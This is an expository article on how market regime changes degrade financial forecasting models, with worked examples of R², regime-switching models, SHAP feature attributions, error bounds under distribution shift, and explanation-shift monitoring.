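# How market regime changes degrade forecasting models, and whether tracking feature importance reveals it

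## Forecasting models, market regimes and feature importance

A forecasting model in finance is a function learned from past data. It uses measurements available today, called features, to predict something not yet known, such as next month's return on a stock, the volatility of an index, or the chance that a borrower will default or that the economy will enter a recession. Such models can lose accuracy when economic conditions change. One proposal for detecting this loss is to track how much each feature contributes to the predictions.

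### What the models predict, and how well

A model of returns estimates a conditional mean, the average return to expect given the current values of the features. For the stock market as a whole, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) tested the features that economists most often propose. These include the ratios of dividends and earnings to price, interest rates, inflation and the yield-curve slope, which is the yield on long-term government bonds minus the yield on short-term ones. Models of individual stocks add features specific to each company, such as its stock's return over the past year (momentum). The function that maps the features to the estimate may be a regression with two coefficients or a neural network with thousands of parameters.

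The usual score is the out-of-sample R², the share by which a model cuts squared error, on data outside its training sample, relative to a benchmark forecast. Write rₜ for the return in month t, r̂ₜ for the model's forecast and r̄ₜ for the average of all returns before that month. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

A score of zero means the model did as well as the historical average, and a negative score means it did worse. Many well-regarded features score below zero. In monthly data, only two of Campbell and Thompson's four valuation ratios beat the average until they ruled out coefficients and forecasts whose sign made no economic sense. With those restrictions, the ratio of smoothed earnings to price scored 0.43%.

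A monthly R² of 0.43% leaves more than 99% of the squared error in place, but Campbell and Thompson argue that it can still matter to investors. For an investor who cares about the mean and variance of the portfolio, trading on the feature raises the average excess return by a proportion of roughly R²/S². Here S is the Sharpe ratio of holding stocks, which is their average return in excess of the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation. The monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 is 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a gain of 36%, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for a moderately risk-averse investor. Part of that gain is compensation for bearing more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. By the same arithmetic, a monthly R² of 10% would imply profits so large that a mistake in the test is the more likely explanation.

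R² values are comparable only if they use the same benchmark. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, report an average R² of 4.9% for 17 US industry portfolios between 1990 and 2016, measured against a forecast of zero. They chose zero because the historical average is a noisy estimate and often predicts worse. But even a constant forecast can have a positive R² against zero. With Campbell and Thompson's Sharpe ratio, a forecaster who knew only the true average return would score about 1.2% against zero and 0% against that average.

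### Regimes and their labels

A regime is a period in which the data behave in roughly the same way, such as an expansion, a recession or a financial crisis. Economists disagree about how literally to take the idea. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, describes two views. On the first, good and bad shocks hit the economy all the time, and a recession is only a run of bad ones. On the second, which he prefers, different dynamics take over in a downturn, for instance when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to reinforce each other. The distinction matters to forecasters because if a recession is only a run of bad shocks, the relations a model learned in the expansion still hold, and it is reasonable to wait out its errors.

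The standard labels for the United States come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Its committee picks the months when economic activity peaked and bottomed out, and the months between a peak and the following trough are a recession. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession is a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, breadth and duration by judgement, with no fixed formula.

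The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee announces a turning point only once it is beyond doubt. Since 1980 its announcements have come between 4 and 21 months after the turning point. It announced the December 2007 peak a year late, in December 2008. In 1991 and 2020 it announced that a recession had begun only after the month it later identified as the recession's end. Researchers can use these dates to evaluate how a model did in past recessions, but nobody could have used them to switch models at the time. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) overlooks this difference when it describes regime transitions in financial markets as observable, which is true of the historical record but much less so of the month in which a transition happens.

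Volatility bands are quicker, since they can label the market the same day if the analyst sets the cut-offs beforehand. The analyst measures how much returns varied over, say, the past 60 trading days and classifies the market as calm, normal or turbulent. Cut-offs based on the whole sample, such as "the most volatile tenth of all months", reintroduce hindsight because they depend on later data. The bands reflect only the size of price swings, so a slow recession can fall in the calm band.

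The third method infers the regime from the data. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated the parameters of a time-series model as the product of a hidden state that jumps between a few values. The analyst never observes the state and can only assign it a probability. In the simplest version, which Hamilton sets out in the 2016 survey, growth in a quarter equals an average for the current state plus random noise, and the state persists or flips with fixed probabilities:

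yₜ = m(sₜ) + εₜ, with P(sₜ = j | sₜ₋₁ = i) = pᵢⱼ

Sorting past quarters by the NBER's dates gives average annualised output growth of 4.5% in expansions and −1.2% in recessions, and growth varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.95 and a recession with probability 0.78. Estimating the model from output figures alone, without the NBER's dates, gives similar probabilities (0.92 and 0.74) and a milder recession average (−0.48%).

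Suppose, for example, that the probability of recession last quarter was 10%. Before this quarter's growth figure arrives, the probability of recession this quarter is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.78 × 0.10, or about 12%. If growth is then −2%, which is about five and a half times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, Bayes's rule raises the probability to 43%. A second quarter at −2% raises it to 76%. One bad quarter is not conclusive because the noise is large relative to the gap between the two averages. The method therefore also has a delay, though a shorter one than the committee's. The recession index that Hamilton describes appears about four months after the quarter it covers.

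### Covariate shift and concept shift

A regime label does not specify what changed in the data. For that, statisticians split the joint distribution of features x and outcome y into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often different feature values occur. P(y | x) describes how likely different outcomes are given those values, which is what a forecasting model is trained to estimate. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, whereas in concept shift P(y | x) changes. Some definitions, such as the one in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), also require P(x) to stay the same in concept shift, so that only one distribution changes in each case. In markets, however, both often change at once.

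The stock market of the 1990s is an example of covariate shift, though not an entirely pure one. Prices rose so far that dividends and earnings, relative to price, fell below almost anything in the record. Regressions fitted to earlier decades then forecast unprecedentedly low returns. The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller did not believe these forecasts, because they thought a linear regression could not be trusted so far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. P(y | x) also changed. As Campbell and Thompson point out, companies had begun to return more cash by buying back their own shares, so a low dividend no longer meant what it once had.

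The yield-curve slope's record as a predictor of recessions illustrates concept shift. A negative slope, with short-term yields above long-term ones, had preceded American recessions for decades. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) fitted a model to the slope and the short-term interest rate over 1960–2018. With an alarm threshold of 33%, the model signalled every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which he sets aside as untypical. The slope turned steeply negative in 2022, and the model signalled a recession for 2024. None came, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still gives February 2020 as the latest peak. When Chinn refitted the model on data through 2026, its pseudo-R², a measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes, fell from 0.30 to 0.25. The refitted model missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 and still raised the false alarm for 2024.

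A changed relation is only one possible explanation of this episode. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), which summarises research by Chinn and Laurent Ferrara, also considers chance, since a recession forecast with 70% probability should fail to occur three times in ten. Chinn and Ferrara get their clearest result by adding an omitted variable, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that goes to paying interest and principal. With it included, the missing recession is no longer a puzzle. If they are right, the probability of recession given the slope changed, while the probability given the slope and the debt burden may not have. Concept shift is therefore relative to the set of features in a model, and an apparent change in how the economy works can be an ordinary movement in an input that the model lacks.

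Covariate shift can be detected sooner than concept shift because it shows up in the features alone. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025), a study of models that identify market lows, runs a typical check. It compares the distributions of its five most important features in the training and test periods and finds no marked difference. This suggests that P(x) was stable but doesn't test whether P(y | x) changed. Detecting concept shift directly requires outcomes, as *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) observes, and outcomes arrive late. A one-year recession forecast takes a year to score, plus the time the NBER takes to date the recession.

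### Training windows, frozen models and retrained models

The training window is the period of past data used to fit a model. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. An expanding window keeps all earlier data. Campbell and Thompson used an expanding window, with at least 20 years of data before the first forecast. The choice of window determines which regimes the training data include. A ten-year rolling window ending in December 2019 contained no recession months by the NBER's dates, while an expanding window that began in 1960 contained every recession since then.

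A frozen model keeps its parameters as new data arrive, while an analyst periodically refits a retrained model on an updated window. In practice, most models are frozen between retrainings. For example, a model retrained each January keeps the same parameters until the next January. Retraining on an expanding window may also change the parameters little, since twelve months of new data are a small addition to fifty years of old data.

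### SHAP values in a two-feature model

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee carried it over to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The "members" are now the features, and the "proceeds" are the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction. To find a feature's share, one adds the features one at a time, notes how far the expected prediction moves when the feature in question enters, and averages that movement over every possible order of entry. For feature j out of p features,

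φⱼ(x) = Σ over S of ( |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here S runs over all sets of features that exclude j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when the features in S take their actual values and the rest remain unknown. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. φⱼ(x) is the SHAP value of feature j for the prediction at x. The SHAP values of all the features sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.

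A small invented model makes this concrete. It predicts a stock's excess return next month, in per cent, from the yield-curve slope in percentage points and the stock's momentum in per cent:

prediction = 0.04 + 0.20 × slope + 0.02 × momentum

In the training data the slope averages 1.5 and momentum averages 8, so the average prediction is 0.50. This month the slope is −0.5, and stock A has momentum of 18. The prediction is 0.04 − 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.30, which is 0.20 below average.

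With two features there are two orders of entry. If the slope enters first, the expected prediction goes from 0.50 to 0.10, a move of −0.40. If momentum enters first, it goes from 0.50 to 0.70, and the slope then takes it from 0.70 to 0.30, again a move of −0.40. The slope's SHAP value is therefore −0.40. The same steps give momentum +0.20, and the two sum to −0.20 as they should. For a linear model with independent features there is a shortcut, which Mougan and colleagues use in their own examples. The SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean:

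φⱼ = aⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

For the slope that is 0.20 × (−0.5 − 1.5) = −0.40, and for momentum 0.02 × (18 − 8) = 0.20.

The independence condition matters because, when features are correlated, a known slope carries some information about the unknown momentum, and an analyst has to decide whether v(S) should use it. Suppose the two features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of only 0.2, and standard deviations of 1 for the slope and 15 for momentum. A slope of −0.5 then implies an expected momentum of 2, compared with a training average of 8. If v(S) takes this into account, the SHAP values become −0.47 and +0.27. Software that ignores the correlation returns −0.40 and +0.20 for the same model and prediction, so two teams can report different attributions for one forecast without either having made an error.

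### From SHAP values to monthly importance

A SHAP value applies to a single prediction. To describe a whole month, analysts average its absolute value over all of that month's predictions. Suppose the model covers four stocks, and the slope is the same for all of them but momentum differs from stock to stock.

| Stock | Momentum | SHAP value of slope | SHAP value of momentum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
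| A | 18 | −0.40 | +0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | −12 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| C | 28 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 8 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The plain average for momentum is only 0.05, because stock B nearly cancels stocks A and C. Using it would make momentum look irrelevant, even though momentum accounts for every difference between the four forecasts. Feature importance is therefore the average of the absolute values, which is 0.40 for the slope and 0.25 for momentum. Dividing each by their total, 0.65, gives a normalised importance of 62% for the slope and 38% for momentum.

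Normalising makes it easier to compare months with large predictions to months with small ones, but it also makes each feature's share depend on the importance of the others. If the slope rises to 1.0 the next month and the four stocks' momentum stays the same, the slope is only half a point from its mean and its importance drops to 0.10. Momentum's share then jumps from 38% to 71%, even though nothing about momentum has changed in the data or the model. An analyst who sees a share move should therefore check the unnormalised figures before naming the feature responsible.

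In a frozen model, these numbers change only when the features change, because the coefficients and training means are fixed. Retraining can also change them. If a new fit halved the slope's coefficient to 0.10 and left everything else as in the first month, the slope's share would fall from 62% to 44%. In both cases the calculation uses only the model and its inputs, not realised returns, so an analyst can finish it on the day of the forecast, and the result does not depend on whether the four predictions prove right.

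## How a regime change damages a trained model

A model that is not retrained applies the same function in a crisis as in the calm years before it. Its errors can grow for four reasons. The relation between features and outcome may change. The features may move into a range where the training data were sparse. Other investors may trade on the same pattern, which weakens it or crowds the trade. Volatility may rise, which makes errors larger even if the relation holds. Several of these often occur together, and the size of the error alone does not identify the cause. The cause matters because old data are misleading in some of these cases and still valuable in others.

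### Four mechanisms

In the previous section's two-feature model, the coefficient on momentum is 0.02. If past winners fall hardest in a sell-off, the true coefficient could become −0.02. The model would still forecast a return of 0.50% for stock C, which has momentum of 28, but that forecast would be 1.12 percentage points too high. This is concept shift, and data from before the change would now pull estimates of the coefficient in the wrong direction. The stocks' momentum may not change, in which case the frozen model's SHAP values, and therefore its feature importance, stay the same.

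A model can also fail while the relation stays the same, if the features take values that the training data barely covered. Suppose the slopes in the training data ran from −0.5 to 3, and expected returns stop falling once the slope drops below −0.5. The linear model fits well inside that range, but at a slope of −2 it wrongly subtracts a further 0.30 points. The error was in the model from the start, and covariate shift exposed it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, gives a forecast that stays flat beyond the edge of the training data. That is right in this example but would be wrong if returns kept falling.

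When a model has many features, its training data covers few of their possible combinations. Ten features, each cut into three levels, have 59,049 possible combinations, but fifty years contain only 600 months. Capponi and colleagues point out that today's combination of company characteristics may have few precedents even when the pricing relation has not changed. Discarding old data would then worsen the shortage, since the few precedents may be decades old.

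If enough investors buy the stocks that a feature favours, they push up prices and reduce later returns, which changes the pattern they were trading on. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), followed 97 published predictors of stock returns. Portfolios built on them earned 26% less after the original study's sample ended, and 58% less after publication. The 26% drop is an upper estimate of how much of the original result came from searching the data until a pattern appeared. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication. This decay can happen without a recession, so regime labels will not detect it.

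Popularity also causes crowding. When many funds hold the same stocks for the same reason, a large sale by one lowers the value of the others' holdings. Losses from crowding can reverse once the selling stops, whereas a published predictor that has lost half its return may never recover it.

Rising volatility is the least harmful of the four and the easiest to mistake for something worse. Suppose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4%, so their variance is 16, and the forecasts explain 0.08 of that 16, an R² of 0.5%. If the standard deviation doubles to 8% and the forecasts remain exactly as good, squared error rises about fourfold and R² falls to about 0.125%. The model does not need fixing, though an investor may want to hold a smaller position in such a market.

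### A bound on the error

Capponi and colleagues combine several of these effects in Theorem 3.1 of the August 2026 version of their paper. It concerns a model f̂ that an analyst picks from some class of functions, for instance all linear functions of the features, by minimising squared error over the last k periods. The yardstick is the best forecast that anyone could make today from the same features, which is the true conditional mean. Eₜ(f) is the excess error of f, its expected squared error in period t minus that of the best forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ,

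Eₜ(f̂) ≲ min Eₜ(f) + M² · ( r + log(1/δ)/n ) + M² · max TV(P_τ, Pₜ)

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". M is a limit on the size of returns and forecasts, and n is the number of observations in the training window.

The first term is misspecification. The minimum runs over every function in the class, so this error remains even if the analyst finds the best one. For example, a straight line cannot follow a curve, however much data the analyst has. A richer class lowers this term.

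The second term is estimation uncertainty, which falls with a longer window and rises with a richer class of functions. The local Rademacher complexity, r, measures how closely the better functions in the class can fit pure noise with the data in the window. For linear models with d features and n observations, r is at most a constant times d/n. Capponi and colleagues use 129 features and daily data, so d/n is about 0.10 over 64 months (about 1,340 trading days) and about 6 over the last month alone.

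The third term is the distance between past and present. TV stands for total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the probability of a daily move of more than 2% is 5% in the calm regime and 35% in the crisis, the distance between the regimes is at least 0.30. The theorem takes the maximum distance over all periods in the window, so one very different month raises the term as much as a hundred equally different months. Lengthening the window therefore never lowers this term.

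Capponi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a manager who fits a model in mid-1990 to the previous five years of data. In August Iraq invades Kuwait, and the oil shock changes how features and returns move together. That autumn, a five-year window still consists mostly of data from before the shock, while a window that begins in August contains too few observations to fit a good model.

The bound shows how its terms change, but it is too loose to indicate much about the size of the error. Daily returns with a standard deviation of 1% have a variance of 0.0001. With M at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the bound, a thousand times the variance of returns. The proof also assumes that data from different periods are independent. Volatility clusters in real markets, so this assumption fails as stated, but Capponi and colleagues can relax it by taking the sequence of market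 states as given.

Total variation also increases with changes that do the model no harm. Two normal distributions with the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, are 0.32 apart. A doubling of volatility would therefore greatly increase the bound's third term even if the conditional mean, which is all the model estimates, stayed the same. Covariate shift also raises the bound, even if the model is correct across the new range of the features. An appendix to the paper gives a refined bound that separates covariate shift from concept shift.

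### The part that no method avoids

A matching lower bound shows that the distance term is unavoidable in the worst case. No estimator can guarantee an error smaller than the same three components across all environments in which every past distribution lies within a distance V of the present one, and the last of these components is of order V. A particular regime change of size V may add much less error, as the volatility example shows.

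Arguments of this kind usually compare two worlds with the same past but different futures. For example, next month's expected return might be +1% in one and −1% in the other. A method that uses only past data must produce the same forecast in both. The safest forecast is zero, which is wrong by one percentage point in either world, and more data from the shared past would not reduce that error.

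*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* applies this construction to a market that switches between a calm regime and a crisis. If the training data are all calm, the unavoidable error is proportional to the probability of entering a crisis times the difference between the regimes. It shrinks only as observations from crises accumulate. The paper also derives an exact identity for a market that is calm today:

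future error − training error = (p − π) × (crisis error − calm error)

Here p is the probability that the next period is a crisis, and π is the share of crisis periods in the training data. The gap is zero if p = π or if the model performs equally well in both regimes.

Suppose a classifier that predicts whether the market will rise was trained on a period without a crisis. It is wrong 35% of the time in calm periods and 55% of the time in crises. If the chance of a crisis next quarter is 5%, Hamilton's quarterly probability of leaving an expansion, the expected rise in the error rate is 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point. If a crisis comes, the error rate rises by 20 points. The 5% probability is assumed in this calculation and has to be estimated separately.

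The paper's results on 25 years of global equity indices are consistent with this. A penalty calculated from the actual share of crisis periods after training has a rank correlation of 0.729 with the gap between training error and later error. A version calculated from the training data alone shows no significant correlation, so the theory can explain a failure after it happens but can't provide a usable warning.

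Regimes persist, which makes the problem harder because neighbouring quarters mostly repeat the same information. The paper's formula groups observations into blocks long enough to count as nearly independent. With Hamilton's transition probabilities, sixty years of quarterly data yield only eight such blocks. The theory also assumes that every crisis comes from the same distribution, which is the favourable case. Capponi and colleagues describe the August 1990 shock as unprecedented in their data, and such a shock would not fit the distribution of earlier crises.

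### How long should the window be?

Example 3.3 in Capponi and colleagues shows how drift, model class and window length interact. One observation arrives in each period. The true relation is a straight line plus a wave,

f*ₜ(x) = cₜ x + γ sin(2πx)

and the line's slope cₜ changes by η every period. The analyst can fit a straight line, which misses the wave, or use a kernel class, a family of smooth curves flexible enough to follow it. For a window of k periods, the three terms of the bound scale as follows:

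linear: γ² + 1/k + kη

kernel: 0 + 1/k^(2/3) + kη

Estimation uncertainty falls more slowly for the kernel class because there is more to estimate. Balancing the last two terms gives a best window of order η^(−1/2) for the linear class and η^(−3/5) for the kernel class. With η = 0.01 and every constant set to one, the best windows are 10 and about 16 periods, respectively. The table also includes a much slower drift and sets the wave height γ to 0.25.

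| Drift η | Class | Best window | Misspecification | Estimation | Drift cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Linear | 10 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.263 |
| 0.01 | Kernel | 16 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.317 |
| 0.0001 | Linear | 100 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.0001 | Kernel | 251 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

When the relation drifts quickly, the straight line has a lower total than the flexible class, even though it is the wrong shape. The reverse is true when the relation drifts slowly. Capponi and colleagues place the boundary at a drift of order γ⁵, which is about 0.001 here. When drift is fast, a kernel model trained on 100 periods has a total of about 1.05, more than three times that of the same class trained on 16 periods.

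Only the scaling in these figures is meaningful. Drift that is 100 times slower lengthens the best window tenfold for the line and about sixteenfold for the curves. The actual window lengths depend on constants that are unknown, and even with all of them set to one, minimising the kernel class's sum exactly gives a window of about 12 rather than 16.

The example has gradual drift, but a crisis often begins with a jump. The same scaling applies to a jump of size D that happened j periods ago. A window that starts after the jump has no error from distance, but its estimation error is 1/j for the linear class. A very long window has almost no estimation error, but its error from distance is D. The short window is better only once j exceeds 1/D, which is 10 periods for a jump of 0.1. For the kernel class, the wait is about 32 periods. Halving the jump doubles the wait for the linear class and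 nearly triples it for the kernel class. So an analyst who detects a regime change on its first day still lacks the data to fit a good new model, and a short recession may end before enough data accumulate.

### Seventeen industries and three recessions

Capponi and colleagues compare simple and complex models on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Each month, for each industry, they fit a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small) and a random forest on the last 64 months, and a second random forest on all available history. For each year, they count the industries in which each model had the highest out-of-sample R².

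Around each of the three recessions in the sample, the ridge regression did better in over half the industries than the random forest trained on all history. More data sometimes hurt outside recessions too. In 1994, 1996 and 2003, among other years, the forest trained on 64 months of data did better in at least half the industries than the one trained on all history.

The ridge regression and the long-history forest differ in both model class and training window, but for the first recession they differ only in model class. The data begin in September 1987, so until January 1993 the whole record was no longer than 64 months and all three models trained on the same observations. The ridge regression's success in 1990 and 1991 is therefore evidence that a simpler model helps when data are scarce, but it cannot show that old data did harm. Comparing the two forests isolates the effect of the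 window from 1993 onwards, but the years that Capponi and colleagues single out for that comparison are years of expansion.

The annual scores also limit the evidence, because the results for 1991, 2001 and 2009 mix recession months with months of recovery. Industries fall together in a crisis, so a majority of the 17 industries is much weaker evidence than a majority of 17 independent tests would be.

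Shortening the window is not always the right response to a crisis. Capponi and colleagues observe that crisis data are noisy, so comparing models takes more data, and that an older crisis may resemble the present one more than last year's calm does. The bound in their theorem doesn't capture the benefit of including a similar older crisis, because it uses a maximum, so adding a period can never reduce the measured difference between past and present. Their procedure, ATOMS, chooses the model and the window anew each month.

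### The yield curve after 2022

The US yield curve inversion is a case where analysts can name the likely causes but cannot yet choose between them. The ten-year Treasury yield fell below the three-month yield in late 2022 and stayed below it for most of the next two years. The NBER has not recorded the recession that Chinn's model signalled for 2024. Since 1980, its committee has taken at most 21 months to announce a peak, so it would very probably have announced any peak in 2023 or 2024 by December 2026. It could still announce a peak in the most recent months.

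Chance is one explanation, but the theorem doesn't cover it because excess error excludes any error the best possible forecast would also have made.

Estimation uncertainty is another possible cause. Chinn's original sample, 1960 to 2018, has about 700 months but only eight recessions, and for a model of when recessions begin, the amount of evidence is much closer to eight observations than to 700. A lack of similar yield curve slopes in the sample is a less likely cause, since the curve had inverted more deeply around 1980.

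The remaining explanation is a change in the relation between the slope and recessions. Chinn and Ferrara's finding that the debt service ratio removes the puzzle fits this explanation rather than misspecification, because the theorem compares a model with the best forecast from the same features. The error from omitting a feature therefore appears in the distance term when that feature takes on unusual values.

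These explanations have opposite implications for retraining. If the slope's link to recessions has permanently weakened, an analyst should give the older decades less weight. If the model lacked a debt variable, those decades contain nearly all the recessions from which anyone could estimate debt's effect, and a short training window would discard them. Chinn's refit of the same features on data through 2026 did not settle which explanation is right.

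### Fund losses without model error: 2007 and 2026

A fund can lose money while its forecasts are no worse than usual. Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital holds $500 million of stocks, a leverage of five. If the stocks fall by 4%, it loses $20 million and has $80 million of capital against $480 million of stocks, a leverage of six. To get back to five, it must sell $80 million of stocks, four times what it lost. Those sales lower the value of other funds with the same holdings, and some of those funds must then sell too. The first fund's forecast of next quarter's returns may still prove right, but it has already sold some of the stocks that would have profited.

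The standard example is August 2007, when funds that used quantitative models to buy some stocks and sell others short suffered losses far outside their experience over three days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing stocks and sells its winners. Without leverage, it lost almost 7% from August 7 to August 9 and regained most of that on August 10. Khandani and Lo did not observe the seller, but they infer that at least one large quantitative portfolio had to liquidate quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call, and that its sales set off others. The quick recovery makes a lasting change in how stock returns behave an unlikely explanation.

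The losses of autumn 2026 were slower and broader. In October, systematic funds, which trade by rules and models, lost 3.6%, and funds that rely on human stock pickers lost 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since Goldman began tracking them in 2016. The overall market's decline explains little of this. The S&P 500 fell only 0.87%, while an index of market-neutral funds, which aim to perform independently of the market, fell 2.48%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*.

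Losses at Chinese funds come closest to showing that stock selection failed. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) covers six types of quantitative strategy that only buy stocks. All six lost more than 10% in October and trailed their benchmark indices, by as much as 4.4 percentage points. A fund that only followed the falling market would have matched its benchmark. Crowding could still explain the shortfall if many funds had picked the same stocks and then sold them together.

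The trade press also blames the losses elsewhere mainly on crowding. Institutional Investor attributes them to the unwinding of crowded positions in AI companies, a reversal of the momentum trade and managers' efforts to cut risk. The trigger in mid-October was a higher-than-expected US inflation figure, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). That article also cites Goldman's observation that funds were mostly selling stocks they owned and making few new bets on a fall. On October 15, stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%. It was the third such day of 2026, after none between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025.

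Some of the selling followed from rules that don't forecast returns. A volatility-control fund with a 10% volatility target keeps about 83% of its capital in stocks when market volatility is 12%, and about 42% when it is 24%. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that such funds sold roughly $400 billion of stocks between mid-October and late November. When one fund sells because measured volatility has risen, its sales could cause losses at other funds.

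November's results were mixed. Quantitative funds that bet on the market's direction lost 3.31%, while market-neutral equity funds gained 0.80%, according to the data firm HFR (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds slip in November as macro leads losses*). One month's gain or loss is weak evidence about the quality of a model. The systematic manager Quantedge, for example, gained 7.2% in October (Hedgeweek, *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*), then lost 9.4% in November and was still up 45% for the year (Hedgeweek, *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*).

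None of these accounts compares the funds' model forecasts with actual outcomes, so the share of the losses that came from model error is unknown. Momentum may have reversed because investors permanently revised their view of AI companies, which would be concept shift for a model trained on the preceding boom, or because sellers who needed cash temporarily pushed prices down. Losses concentrated in the stocks that most funds held, followed by a recovery in those stocks, would be evidence of forced selling. The gain of market-neutral funds in November is consistent with such a recovery but too small to establish it, particularly as the October and November figures come from different indices.

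Retraining during a forced sale can make a model worse, because returns from the sale enter the training data like any others. An analyst who refitted the simulated 2007 strategy on the evening of August 9, giving most weight to the latest days, might have concluded that losing stocks keep losing and reversed the trades one day before the rebound.

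## The case for watching feature importance

A lender whose model predicts default within a year must wait a year to learn the outcome of the first loan. If a recession begins in the meantime, the lender keeps using the model without being able to measure its accuracy. Advocates of attribution monitoring propose tracking SHAP values during that wait, since they can be computed without outcomes. They argue that SHAP values show which changes in the data affect the predictions, and through which features.

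### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) divides monitoring into two stages. Supervised monitoring compares predictions with outcomes. Unsupervised monitoring comes earlier, after the model has processed new data but before anyone acts on the predictions. An alarm at this stage could prevent a bad decision, but the accuracy of the predictions is not yet known.

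Judging a return-forecasting model takes longer than the forecast horizon because returns are so noisy. If a model of a single index has a true monthly R² of 0.5%, it takes about 800 months of outcomes to distinguish its skill from zero by two standard errors. A model of many stocks needs fewer months, but one bad month is still weak evidence that the model has degraded.

Two older kinds of monitor also work without outcomes. Input monitors test whether the distribution of the features has changed, and prediction monitors test whether the distribution of the forecasts has changed. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Unsupervised Model Monitoring through Explanation Shift*, both produce too many false positives and false negatives.

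An input monitor can raise false alarms. If the earlier model of slope and momentum also included the oil price with a coefficient of zero, a jump in the oil price would set off the monitor without affecting any forecast. The oil price's SHAP value would stay at zero. Large models produce more false alarms because they have more features to test. An analyst who tests 129 features each month at the 5% level should expect six or seven alarms a month even if nothing has changed.

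Input monitors can also miss changes, because many of them test one feature at a time. Two features may each keep their usual distribution while the correlation between them rises, as often happens in a crisis. Prediction monitors miss changes that cancel out, such as when one feature starts pushing forecasts up by as much as another pushes them down.

A frozen model's SHAP values change only if its feature values do, and its predictions can change in distribution only if the SHAP values do. An ideal input monitor would therefore catch everything an attribution monitor does. Attributions filter out changes in features the model doesn't use, but still show changes whose effects cancel out in the forecast.

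### The explanation-shift detector

Mougan and colleagues call a change in the distribution of SHAP values an explanation shift. Their detector turns the comparison of old and new SHAP values into a classification problem:

1. The analyst trains the forecasting model and freezes it.
2. The analyst computes SHAP values for observations from the training period that were not part of the training sample, and labels each of them 0. Leaving out the training sample itself guards against overfitting.
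3. The analyst computes SHAP values for the new observations and labels each of them 1.
4. A second model, usually a logistic regression, learns to predict the label from the SHAP values on a random half of the combined data.
5. The analyst scores this classifier on the other half and reads its coefficients.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen new observation above a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, so the model treats new data much as it treated the old. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. Its coefficients indicate which features' SHAP values distinguish the two.

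Suppose the slope in the two-feature model averages 1.5 in the training period and −0.5 over a long inversion, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, while momentum's distribution stays the same. With a coefficient of 0.20, the slope's average SHAP value falls by two standard deviations, from 0 to −0.40. The classifier's AUC is then about 0.92. Its coefficient on the slope's SHAP value is large and negative, and its coefficient on momentum's is close to zero, so the analyst can identify the slope as the source of the shift.

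A logistic regression on the raw features would also reach 0.92 here. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP values are the features centred and multiplied by constants, which does not affect how well a classifier can separate them. The detector can improve on the same classifier applied to the raw features only if the model ignores some features or uses them non-linearly.

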